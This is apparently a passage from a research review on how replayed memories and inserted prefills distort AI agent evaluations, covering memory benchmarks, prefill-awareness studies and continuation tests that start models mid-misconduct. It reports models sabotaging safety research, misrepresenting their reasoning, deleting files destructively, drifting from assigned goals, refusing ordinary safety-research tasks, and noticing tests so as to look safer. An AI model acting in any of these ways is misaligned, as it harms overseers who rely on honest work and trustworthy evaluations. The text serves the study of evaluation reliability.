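With GPT-5.1 answering the questions, the fixed history favoured the plain model, which reads the whole log in its context window. Agents with separate memory, especially those using LangMem or A-MEM, did relatively better on their own games, where A-MEM scored 49.9% and the plain model 49.7%. With a lead that small, the fixed history would probably have put the plain model ahead and made the memory system seem unnecessary. Li and colleagues suggest that a complete shared log suits a model good at reading long texts, whereas storing and searching help more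 when an agent has seen only what its own actions revealed.

This partly agrees with the conversation results, where the seven set-ups that extract facts beat the plain model by an average of 0.061 in live conversations and 0.053 on replay. But the two other memory designs showed the opposite pattern. Searching raw text had a bigger advantage on replay, and the running notes did worse against the plain model in live conversations. Both studies show that the source of the history can change how memory systems compare with plain models, but they don't support a general rule about whether replay favours memory systems or plain models.

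The comparison is also less controlled in the games, because *EMemBench*'s questions change with the game, while *AMemGym* asks the same questions in both conditions. An agent that dies early has less to remember. With Mem0, average accuracy was 44% in runs that ended before the 200-step limit and 29% in runs that reached it, and the drops were smaller with the other memory systems. Game length could therefore explain some of the difference between results on own and fixed histories. Li and colleagues can remove differences in length by restricting the questions to, for example, the first 50 steps, but the events in those steps would still differ. Chance also affects the results, as GPT-5.1's accuracy on the text games had a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points across random seeds.

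Li and colleagues also compare their results with LoCoMo, where external memory improved accuracy on questions about time by 17 to 35 points. They report that the same methods reduced it by 7 to 14 points in the games, and they take this as a sign that fixed and personal histories measure different things. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the drops come from one model, Qwen3-32B. With GPT-5.1 in the same games, LangMem raised accuracy on questions about time from 54% to 70%, and A-MEM raised it to 63%. The choice of model matters at least as much here as who produced the history, and a chat about someone's life differs from an adventure game in many other ways.

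### Learning from comments on someone else's answers

Off-policy data can also come from a system similar to the agent. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether systems improve when they remember what users said about earlier answers. In most of the off-policy tests, Qwen3-8B first answers a set of training tasks without a memory system, and a simulated user comments on the answers. Each memory system, also running on Qwen3-8B, then loads these exchanges and attempts new tasks. In the on-policy version, the memory system answers a batch of tasks itself and stores the comments on its own answers before moving on to the next batch.

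The off-policy version is closer to real use than a replay of GPT-4.1's conversations, because the same model wrote the answers. But once a system has learned something and its answers change, the recorded comments are still about its old answers. Suppose the shop's assistant has learned to ask a manager about refunds above €100. In a replay, it keeps reading complaints that it forgot to ask. If it also starts asking about €5 refunds, no recorded customer complains.

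Ai and colleagues found that none of the three specialised memory systems, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, consistently beat simple search over the stored text. On general-interest tasks, for example, the best simple search scored 0.658, A-Mem 0.624 and MemoryOS 0.589. This casts doubt on how well these systems use recorded feedback. It doesn't show which would perform best after learning from its own mistakes, so it neither supports nor contradicts the ranking changes in *AMemGym*. A full live comparison would also be hard to get. Ai and colleagues report on-policy results only for systems that finish within a day, because some of the others would need days or weeks.

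Even within this benchmark, "off-policy" means different things. For tasks that require knowledge of earlier conversations, such as those from LoCoMo, the researchers generated a separate set of exchanges for each memory system. When they switched to the larger Qwen3-32B, they kept the exchanges written with Qwen3-8B. To judge how far a recorded history is from the agent's own, a reader has to check which model wrote it and whether that model had the same memory system.

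### Acting on memories from earlier sessions

A customer-support assistant does more than answer questions about the past. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives agents 701 tasks that each span several sessions. An agent might buy a camera in one session and a lens that fits it in a later one, or plan a group trip as more people join with new wishes. The memory starts empty, and only the agent's own sessions add to it.

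He et al. report that agents with near-perfect results on LoCoMo do poorly here. Averaged over the five kinds of task, the systems completed between 9% and 20% of tasks. None of the systems with external memory or document search completed any shopping task, although they got 27% to 56% of individual purchases right. No system of any type completed a group-trip task.

The tasks changed along with the source of the memories, so these results don't prove that replayed conversations exaggerate how good agent memory is. Recalling that a friend prefers Italian food is much easier than filling a 30-slot itinerary around several people's wishes, even when the agent has all the notes it needs. Success also fell as agents got further into a task. An agent's own early mistakes could have spoiled its later sessions, as in the racing-game example, but later steps also depend on more earlier facts. To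 separate these causes, evaluators could run the same later sessions twice, once with the agent's own memory and once with the records of another agent that had made the right choices.

The results show that LoCoMo scores are a poor guide to whether an agent can complete long tasks, but they are less helpful for choosing a memory system. There are only 40 mathematics tasks and 20 physics tasks, so solving one more physics problem raises the physics success rate by five percentage points. *Harness the Memory* (2026), a comparison of ways to store agent memory, reran two of the task types with the small model Qwen3-8B. Every method satisfied only 2.6% to 4.0% of the travel constraints on average. In the original tests, which used a stronger model, the same measure ranged from 0% to 52%, which was wide enough to tell good systems from bad ones.

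## Can models tell that earlier turns were not their own?

Replayed conversations and prefills both attribute text to the model that it did not write. For example, an evaluator might insert a turn in which a shop's AI assistant promises a customer €300, then check whether the assistant pays. If the assistant can tell that it never made the promise, it may ignore the promise even though it would have kept one of its own. The test would then make the assistant look more careful than it is.

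*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* defines prefill awareness as a model's ability to distinguish its own past output from output that someone else has inserted or edited. The researchers, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, measure detection and resistance separately. A model detects a prefill if it says, when asked directly, that some of the text is not its own. It resists a prefill if its reply moves away from the inserted position and back to its usual answer, even if it never comments on the text.

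A model can recognize that an earlier turn wasn't its own without refusing to act on it, and vice versa. For example, the assistant might say that it didn't make the €300 promise but pay anyway, or it might refuse to pay while believing that the promise was its own mistake.

### A test with harmless questions

A model may reject an inserted turn in which it plans to seize power simply because the plan is harmful. It might reject an inserted political opinion because it reasons that an assistant like itself wouldn't express one. Neither reaction shows that the model noticed an edit. The researchers therefore asked about trivial preferences, such as whether it prefers indie or blockbuster games.

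GPT-5 wrote 3,000 of these questions, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept a question for that model only if all seven answers agreed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 of these stable preferences. Eight models had enough stable preferences and accepted prefills. Each model has its own set of questions, so comparisons between models are rough.

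Say a model usually chooses indie games. The researchers can push it towards blockbusters in three places:

- **Its reasoning.** The reply opens with a train of thought that leans towards blockbusters and breaks off mid-sentence. The model has to continue from there.
- **The start of its answer.** The reply opens with about 25 words in praise of blockbusters, again cut off mid-sentence.
- **A past turn.** A complete earlier reply chooses blockbusters, and the user then asks for one final answer.

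After the model replies, the researchers ask it whether any of its earlier text came from someone else. The model must answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. The researchers also ask the same question about replies they had not altered, to measure the false positive rate.

In the main tests, the model being tested had written the inserted text itself, after being told to argue for a given side. Evaluators often use text from another model, so this text was closer to the model's own style than most prefills are.

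### Detection and resistance come apart

The table shows what Opus 4.5 did when the inserted text opposed its usual preference.

| Where the text was inserted | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted without detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Past turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never flagged an untouched reply, so when it did answer "not me", it was right. The researchers combine the two kinds of accuracy into one score:

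balanced accuracy = ½ (share of tampered replies flagged + share of untouched replies accepted)

Random guessing scores 50%. A model that detects 35% of prefills with no false positives scores (35 + 100) / 2 = 67.5%, even though it misses nearly two out of three prefills.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected more tampering than Opus, flagging 89% of tampered reasoning and 66% of tampered openings, with a false positive rate of at most 4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the three open-weight models (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3) detected almost none.

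Resistance was only weakly correlated with detection (0.08 across all models and conditions). Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer in 49% of the tests with tampered reasoning, about half the time without detecting anything. With a tampered opening, it tended to continue the text and then disown it. An evaluator who measures only detection will therefore miss many cases in which the inserted text failed to put the model in the intended state.

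Detection rates also depend on how the model is asked. Opus 4.5 flagged 95% of tampered reasoning when it could reason before answering. Either allowing this reasoning or explaining how prefills work and what signs to look for raised balanced accuracy on past turns from near chance to about 70%. Accuracy fell in every condition when the question didn't mention prefill attacks. The usual detection rate of 9% to 35% is therefore closer to a minimum than to a fixed property of the model.

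Warning Opus 4.5 at the start of the conversation changed its later answers and raised its resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points. But the model also abandoned its own untouched past answer in 12% of cases, up from 1%, so a warning can disturb the behaviour that the evaluator wants to observe.

### Which cues matter?

The researchers tested whether models detect a prefill by its style by having other models reword the inserted text while keeping its arguments. Rewording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and almost 23 for Haiku 4.5. For Opus 4.5, that would raise a 10% chance of detection to about 34%. Rewording made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash, for which the position the text argued for mattered more.

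Some models that missed one change in style noticed a more obvious one. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of prefills written in capital letters but 96% of those in cutesy internet slang. Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 missed more than 90% of even the slang prefills.

Resistance depended on the model's own preference, and rewording had almost no effect on it. The odds that a model would abandon the inserted position were 6.5 to 32 times as high when the text opposed its usual answer as when it agreed. Part of this difference follows from the definition of resistance, because a model that always returns to its usual answer counts as resisting only if the text opposes that answer. Better evidence comes from questions on which Opus 4.5's initial preference was less consistent. It resisted more often as its preference became more consistent, while detection hardly changed.

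The researchers also sorted 2,322 of Opus's explanations for answering "not me". When the reasoning had been tampered with, 97% of the explanations mentioned an odd structure, mostly a visible block of thinking that Opus rarely produces for a casual question. Closed models don't let outsiders write into their hidden reasoning, so the researchers had put a thinking block into the visible reply. But the published examples of untouched replies also contain such a block, and Opus flagged none of the untouched replies in the main test. The block alone therefore can't explain the detections, even though Opus often cited it.

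With tampered openings, 77% of the explanations mentioned style, and 57% mentioned claims that don't suit an AI, such as enjoying the taste of a sweet. With past turns, style was again the most common reason (69%), followed by a contradiction between the earlier answer and the latest one (50%). That contradiction often exists only because Opus has already gone back to its usual answer, so resisting a prefill can help a model detect it afterwards.

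The researchers also used 331 higher-stakes questions about ethics, power-seeking, deception and similar matters. Compared with the harmless questions, Opus's resistance to tampered reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, but its balanced accuracy fell from 67% to 53%, close to guessing. Opus disowned the inserted text in almost none of the 493 replies in which it resisted. Instead, it complained about a loaded question or described the earlier answer as its own mistake. This is partly good news for safety tests, which are usually meant to show how a model handles its own mistakes.

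### Who wrote this transcript?

Agent transcripts are long and contain tool calls, errors and other possible clues about who wrote them. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* tests models on 500 synthetic transcripts in which an agent does something seriously wrong, such as copying a model's weights to an outside server or sabotaging research. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked whether they looked realistic. The researchers cut each transcript off partway through the misconduct, let the tested model continue, and then asked it whether it had written the earlier messages.

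Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of these transcripts. Measuring the false positive rate would require transcripts in which Opus itself had behaved just as badly, which the researchers found hard to obtain. If Opus would never disown its own misconduct, its balanced accuracy would be (88 + 100) / 2 = 94%. If Opus would also disown its own misconduct 88% of the time, it would be (88 + 12) / 2 = 50%, and the 88% would show only that Opus doesn't associate itself with such behaviour.

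The continuations raise the same doubt. GPT-5.2 avoided further misconduct in about 94% of cases and Claude 3 Haiku, a much older model, in about 58%. Newer models may behave better, or they may be better at noticing misconduct, prefills or tests, and the rates don't show which of these explains the gap. Opus 4.5 openly admitted that the earlier actions were wrong in about 48% of cases, the highest rate, while most models did so in less than 10%.

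A proper control is possible for ordinary transcripts. Six models worked on coding tasks from SWE-bench, harmless agent tasks and everyday chats, and each then judged whether it had written a given transcript. The table gives balanced accuracy for five of the models, first with a plain question and then with one that explained prefills and listed signs to look for.

| Model | Coding tasks | Agent tasks | Chats |
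|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% / 77% | 50% / 73% | 52% / 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% / 86% | 49% / 63% | 50% / 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% / 67% | 67% / 57% | 52% / 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% / 58% | 73% / 78% | 74% / 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% / 46% | 53% / 50% | 50% / 50% |

No model does well in every setting. Opus 4.5 recognises its own coding work but is near chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 does the opposite. If models had a general ability to recognise their own text, their scores should vary less between settings.

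Some answers had little to do with authorship. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to identify a coding transcript as their own if the work had succeeded. After reading a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini answered that it remembered the whole thought process. Opus 4.6 instead answered "not me" to almost every coding transcript, including most of its own successful ones. This makes the missing control for the misconduct transcripts more worrying, because it shows that a Claude model can deny work it did.

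Inspect, the evaluation framework that the researchers used, left another clue. When it reloaded saved transcripts, it added hidden tags to messages from GPT-5.2. The tested model received the tags, but the transcript viewer didn't show them, so a person checking the chats there would have missed them. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as evidence. On chats, its "attribution rate", apparently the share of "not me" answers, was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. On coding tasks, it was 43% with them and 51% without, a difference of only about four transcripts.

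### Noticing is not the same as saying so

Because each model had produced its own transcripts, differences in the work could affect these scores. The researchers therefore gave 14 models the same 198 conversations from public datasets. In some versions, they replaced one of the assistant's turns with text from another source. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how likely a given turn was to have a different source from the rest.

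The score is AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen replaced turn as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original turn, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.80. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.34, so it tended to rate the original turns as more suspicious.

This result doesn't show that Opus 4.6 recognises its own writing, because it hadn't written the original turns either. It could have found the replacement by looking for a turn that didn't match the others, such as a formal list of resources in the middle of a casual chat.

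When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned tampering. In one test, a passage about a software library interrupted a conversation about a Holocaust denier. Claude Sonnet 4 rated it 100 out of 100 for tampering when asked, but ignored it when continuing the conversation. The models were also about as likely to continue normally after a replaced turn as after an original one.

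*Prefill awareness*, a March 2026 forum post by Africa, Souly and colleagues from the same group, describes the ability as shallow, inconsistent across models and datasets, and rarely spontaneous. The June paper calls it "substantial". The two descriptions are compatible if "substantial" refers to some recent models, especially Claude models, when asked directly.

### Do other studies agree?

Studies of tampered reasoning have found less awareness. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four open-weight models on difficult science, general knowledge and mathematics questions. They changed half of the reasoning traces and told the models that this might have happened. The models' accuracy at detecting changes was mostly only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and the difference was often not statistically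 significant. This held even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning or swapped in another model's reasoning on the same problem. Without the warning, the models did no better than chance.

The models were also about as good at finding changes in another model's reasoning as in their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models notice oddities in general and have no special knowledge of their own thinking. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, the models located it in 42.5% to 89.5% of the general knowledge questions. They almost never found reworded or deleted steps.

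Napa and colleagues describe an earlier, informal study by Cywiński and colleagues (2025) with a similar result. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B rarely flagged edits to their reasoning. They were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision, which is the kind of edit an evaluator makes by inserting a bad decision.

None of this contradicts the results for Opus 4.5. Napa and colleagues couldn't test closed models, because the developers don't let outsiders edit the hidden reasoning, but they suspect that these models would do best. How the model is asked also matters. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* got its 95% only after letting Opus think about possible tampering. *From Simulation to Enaction* gives its model even more help, including a stated 50% probability of a prefill and several signs to check for.

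Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, used prefills to get ten open-weight models to answer harmful requests. They then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models claimed the answer as intended 25.3% of the time on average. Whether this reflects recognition depends on how often they claim answers given without a prefill. Qwen3-14B claimed about 87% of its answers without a prefill and 13% of its prefilled ones, the largest gap in the study. The models with 3 or 4 billion parameters showed little or no gap, or a reversed one.

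When asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", Qwen3-14B and two other Qwen models almost always answered no, with or without a prefill. Whether a model appears aware of a prefill can therefore depend on which question it is asked.

Models that disowned a prefilled answer mostly cited safety or refusal. When the researchers removed a direction in the models' internal activations that is linked to refusing, the gap between prefilled and ordinary answers fell to almost zero, although removing a random direction often reduced it too. This supports the suspicion about Opus's 88% that a model can disown a harmful answer because it is harmful, without knowing who wrote it.

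Nguyen and colleagues took their first question from Lindsey's *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*. They report that Lindsey injected concepts into models' internal activations and found that the models could sometimes name a concept before it appeared in the text. If so, a model may have some information about its own processing beyond the words it can read. But this ability falls well short of reliably identifying who wrote an earlier turn, and in the prefill studies most of the identifiable clues were in the text.

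### Which way does the test go wrong?

Suppose an agent continues misconduct at a rate a when it believes the earlier steps were its own, and at a rate b when it believes that someone inserted them. If it takes the transcript for foreign in a share h of test runs, the test measures

(1 − h) × a + h × b

Suppose an agent continues misconduct at rate a when it takes the earlier steps to be its own, and at rate b when it recognises them as someone else's, which happens in a fraction h of test cases. If the agent always recognises its own steps in real use, its true rate is a, so the test's error is h × (b − a). An agent less willing to continue someone else's misconduct has b below a, so it will look safer in the test than it is.

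If a = 30% and b = 5%, setting h to 88%, the share of misconduct transcripts that Opus 4.5 disowned, gives a test result of 12% × 30% + 88% × 5% = 8%. Setting h to 1%, roughly the upper limit for unprompted remarks in the controlled conversations, gives 29.75%. Neither value of h measures what the agent believed when it chose its next action. Asking the agent afterwards may prompt a suspicion it didn't have before, and an agent that says nothing may still have been suspicious.

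The error could also run in the opposite direction, because an agent that recognises an inserted history might treat the situation as a role play and continue more readily than it would if it believed the situation was real. Opus 4.5 followed many tampered openings that it later disowned, but this doesn't show that it followed them because it had noticed the tampering.

The error in the test depends on how much more often the agent disowns an inserted history than a real one. If Opus also disowned its own misconduct 88% of the time, the test would match real use on this point, however wrong its answers about authorship were. Without a control, the size of the error is unknown. The success bias depends on the same comparison. A model that disowns failed work may criticise it more freely, and *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* cites earlier research in which models judged actions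 more kindly if they seemed to be their own. But this inflates results on a self-correction test only if the model disowns inserted failures more often than real ones. Hidden tags do create such a difference, because they appear only in the test.

Agents probably also look safer when they resist inserted text without detecting it. If the shop's assistant had made the €300 promise itself, something would have caused it to, such as a misread rule or a strong tendency to please the customer. That cause may still affect the assistant when the payment is due. An inserted promise has no such cause behind it, so the assistant can easily return to its usual behaviour. This can happen even in models that detect nothing, since all eight models in the preference test resisted text that opposed their preferences more often than text that matched them.

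Prefill awareness is less of a problem for memory benchmarks. An assistant asked only whether a user has moved to Leeds has little reason to answer differently because another model wrote the earlier replies. These studies offer no direct evidence about planted memory records, because they altered replies and reasoning but not records. Style may be a weaker clue in records than in replies, because a separate memory manager often writes the records.

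## What does a test show when it starts a model in the middle of misconduct?

A continuation evaluation starts the model partway through a course of action and measures whether it carries on. For example, the evaluator might give the shop's assistant a transcript in which it knowingly approved two refunds that broke the rules, followed by a third such request. If the assistant approves that one too, it may be dishonest or just copying the earlier turns. If it refuses, it may be honest or may have noticed that it never approved the first two.

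Safety researchers mostly use these tests for more serious misconduct, such as an AI research assistant sabotaging the safety research it is supposed to help with. The results are easier to interpret alongside results from tests where the model has to start the misconduct itself.

### Starting with a clean record

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 without prefilling any misconduct. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company. The researchers used Petri, an open-source tool in which another language model plays the user and makes up the results of tool calls. On its own, Petri often produced unconvincing tools and replies, so the researchers imitated the system prompt and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

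In every scenario, the model had to improve, change or monitor an AI model, and it had opportunities to do the job badly on purpose. The scenarios varied in the aim of the research, the kind of work, whether the model was working on itself, and whether a user was present. An automated judge flagged a few runs as sabotage, but people reviewed a subset of these and found only false alarms. Refusals were much more common. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined to help with safety research, for example when it would reduce a model's autonomy. Such runs reveal little about sabotage, because a model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it.

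Even here, the evaluator had some control over the state. The model playing the user could go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else if the tested model refused or said it was being tested. The last version of a conversation is therefore partly selected for not containing refusals or suspicion. To account for this, Souly and colleagues calculate separate results for the last version, any version and the average of all versions.

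Finding no sabotage also doesn't rule out a low rate. Even a thousand runs without sabotage would rule out only rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. And because all four models had the same result, the test can't show which is most likely to sabotage research.

### Taking over a transcript that contains misconduct

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes an unnamed outside tester's results for both kinds of test. Mythos Preview never compromised the research when it began from a clean start. In the continuation test, each model took over a transcript that already contained small actions, or reasoning, aimed at compromising the research.

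| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried on compromising the research | 12% (early version), 7% (later version) | 3% | 4% |
| Output didn't match the model's reasoning, among runs that carried on | 65% | 5% | 8% |
| Mentioned a possible test, clean start | 12% | 0% | 16% |
| Mentioned a possible test, continuation | 2.2% | 0.5% | 3.9% |

The models differ much more when the second row is included. If the 65% comes from the early version of Mythos Preview, as most of the tester's results do, that version continued the misconduct and misrepresented its reasoning in 12% × 65% = 7.8% of all runs. The figure for Opus 4.6 is 3% × 5% = 0.15%, which may be only one or two transcripts.

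These rates are conditional on misconduct already being under way. Anthropic notes that a model in real use would first have to start compromising research itself, so the test is not a direct proxy for behaviour in deployment. Multiplying 12% by an estimate of how often the model starts wouldn't give a reliable deployment rate, because whatever made it start could also make it more likely to continue.

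Comparing the models is safer, but only if they react to the inserted turns in the same way. Suppose two models would each continue their own misconduct 10% of the time and never continue misconduct they recognise as someone else's. If the first recognises 30% of the inserted transcripts and the second 70%, they will score 7% and 3%, which are the scores of the later Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. The gap would reflect only how often each model recognises that it didn't write the transcript. This is a real possibility, because Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the misconduct transcripts in the prefill study.

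The gap could also be due to chance. Anthropic gives percentages without sample sizes. With 500 transcripts per model, the difference between 7% and 3% would be almost three standard errors, but with 100 it would be just over one.

Anthropic also uses inserted turns in its automated audit, in which another model investigates the tested model in about 2,300 sessions. The investigator can add complete harmful turns as if the tested model had written them, and one of the audit's scores covers what the tested model does next. The investigator could also leave a half-finished reply for the tested model to complete. Anthropic describes this technique as more powerful and says it has not been generally available to outside users since Opus 4.6. Outside attackers therefore usually can't use it on these models, so results from half-finished replies are less relevant to their attacks.

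In a related test, Anthropic cut internal coding sessions just before a model did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 choose the next action. Both were destructive less than half the time, although every original session had gone wrong at that point. Mythos Preview was destructive less often than Opus 4.6 on sessions from either model, but the size of its lead depended heavily on which model the sessions came from. Anthropic also warns that when real sessions are chosen because they went wrong, a new model that is just as reckless, but in different situations, will look safer than it is.

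### Why might a model carry on?

A model that continues the misconduct may do so because it is disposed to misbehave, because it is imitating the pattern in its context window, or because it is staying consistent with what look like its own past choices. Some of the best evidence on the last two explanations comes from research on goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal in its system prompt.

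Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had agents manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt told them to maximise profit, while emails from stakeholders urged them to care about emissions. GPT-4o-mini drifted from the profit goal over 30 steps, but all the newer models stayed close to zero drift. The researchers then had the newer models continue one of GPT-4o-mini's drifting runs for 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had barely drifted when they started from scratch, now moved further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

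A clean start would therefore have missed a weakness in several models. However, all the takeovers began from the same GPT-4o-mini run, so the ten repetitions per model show how much the models' behavior varied after that run, not how they would respond to other runs.

The measure also mixes new decisions with old ones. If S is the amount invested in line with the system prompt's goal and M the amount invested against it, then

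drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / total budget

Suppose an agent that should maximise profit inherits €800,000 in low-emission shares and receives another €200,000 to invest. If it puts all the new money into the most profitable shares but sells nothing, its drift score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.8) = 0.8. Menon and colleagues saw this pattern in another experiment, in which the agent had to pursue low emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, most models invested new money correctly but kept the old shares. The researchers count this as drift because the system prompt told the agents to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. But failing to repair inherited damage is different from causing more.

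Inherited holdings may also help explain why the effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. An agent there inherits no holdings to sell off and can correct the whole queue at once. In the pressure test, only Qwen3-235B kept noticeably departing from its assigned goal after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. Menon and colleagues think the effect was weaker mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. An evaluator could separate the influence of the text from that of the holdings by keeping GPT-4o-mini's transcript but resetting the portfolio.

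An earlier study by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, *Technical Report* (2025), which introduced the stock-trading test, provides some evidence for imitation. They replaced the agent's earlier messages, tool calls and tool results with random characters but kept the user's messages. The more of these meaningless turns the context contained, the more the agents drifted. Random characters express no decision, so the agents can't have been sticking to a past choice. They seem to have picked up a habit of not responding sensibly. This shows that imitation can produce drift, but not that it explains every case of continued misconduct.

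Consistency is harder to isolate. In one of Menon and colleagues' tests, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed the original system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the version of Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Flash had adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift, but here it dropped its own earlier goal, so a model isn't always more likely to continue its own past behavior than another model's. However, the two tests differed in length and goal, and none of the models had done anything wrong in the first 15 steps.

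In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge their own bad actions more leniently. They had ten models rate the same action in a user message and in the model's own turn. In one test, the models wrote code patches and then rated how correct they were. When the patch appeared in a user message, the ratings separated working from failing patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn, and to 0.92 when the patch appeared as an earlier turn of its own. The models mainly overrated their failing patches. In another test, they were five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions when it appeared as their own work.

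The effect was much weaker, or absent, for code written by another model, even when that code appeared in the tested model's own turn. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC, for example, stayed at 0.99. Telling the model "you wrote this" in a user message also made little difference. If leniency towards its own work makes a model more willing to continue misconduct, a test that uses a transcript written by someone else will understate the risk.

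That step from ratings to actions is still untested. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, and a model could rate its action as harmless without repeating it. The bias also appeared in some tests with foreign text, including computer-use scenarios with phishing emails and fake malware warnings. In the earlier-turn test, the researchers saved the model's patch and put it back as a prefill, and much of the bias remained. So text that an evaluator inserts may still produce the bias if the model originally wrote it.

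### Why might a model stop?

A model that stops may be behaving well, may have recognised that the earlier turns were not its own, or may suspect a test. An artificial state can cause that suspicion, but Souly and colleagues point out that the task itself can too. They ran ordinary coding tasks in their simulated environment and had models compare the results with real Claude Code sessions. The best model picked out the simulated ones 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to identify, and the models often cited the high stakes. A real task with equally high stakes would presumably raise the same suspicion, so the test result could still apply to real use. Suspicion that arises only from odd tool results or an implausible history has no counterpart in real use.

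Newer models may be better at noticing these signs. Anthropic's system card describes a similar experiment that ran ordinary tasks through the software that generated the continuation transcripts. Opus 4.6 distinguished the results from real use with 80% accuracy, Mythos Preview with 74% and Sonnet 4.6 with 68%. Yet the models rarely mentioned that they might be in a test while continuing a transcript. Mythos Preview and Sonnet 4.6 did so less often than when they started without an inserted history, so such a history doesn't necessarily make models more suspicious, or at least more likely to say so.

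*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* uses probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect when a model suspects a test but doesn't say so. In scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, most of the open-weight models studied almost never mentioned a test. The probes indicated that their awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario looked. Removing system prompt instructions that asked the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated the awareness. Even a perfectly formatted transcript that starts a model in the middle of misconduct could therefore look like a test if the misconduct makes no sense for the agent's job.

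It is less clear whether suspicion changes what a model does. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that newer open-weight models say more often that they may be in a test, and that this makes models look safer than they are. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that talking about being tested caused one model, Kimi K2.5, to refuse more requests on the FORTRESS benchmark. It also describes experiments by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which reasoning about a possible test made models less likely to take covert actions.

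Other researchers found little effect. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* describes a study of eight open-weight models on four benchmarks, in which using prefills to add or remove thoughts about being tested hardly changed the models' answers. However, an inserted thought may influence a model less than one of its own, as with other prefills. The researchers also compared unedited runs with and without such thoughts, which avoids this problem but doesn't show whether the thoughts caused any difference. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who found that increasing or decreasing models' awareness of a test changed their behaviour by different amounts and in different directions. Evaluators therefore can't correct a continuation rate by assuming that suspicion always makes a model behave better.

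### Telling the explanations apart

A single continuation rate can't decide between these explanations, but changing one part of the test can separate any two of them.

| Possible explanations | Change to the test | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on because of a disposition, or by imitation | The same harm now requires a different kind of action | A model with the disposition may take the new action, while an imitating model repeats the old one or stops |
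| Carries on by imitation, or for consistency | Show the earlier steps as another agent's log in a user message | Imitation can persist because the pattern is still there, while consistency gives no reason to carry on |
| Carries on because of a disposition, or for consistency | Offer the same opportunity after a clean history | Misconduct here points to a disposition |
| Stops out of good conduct, or because the turns are foreign | Use misconduct that the model produced itself | If it carries on more often, the foreign turns had made it look better |
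| Stops out of good conduct, or because it suspects a test | Keep the earlier turns but make the task and tools more like real use | If it carries on more often, suspicion had made it look better |
| Stops because the turns are foreign, or because it suspects a test | Present the history as a handover from another agent in a realistic job | A model that objects to foreign turns still stops, while one that suspected a test because of them may carry on |

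In the refund example, the evaluator could show the assistant a log in which a colleague approved the first two refunds. If the assistant refuses the third request in this version but approves it when the same refunds appear in its own turns, consistency with its own earlier actions is a better explanation than imitation. Each comparison also needs enough runs to detect a difference between rates that may both be below 10%.

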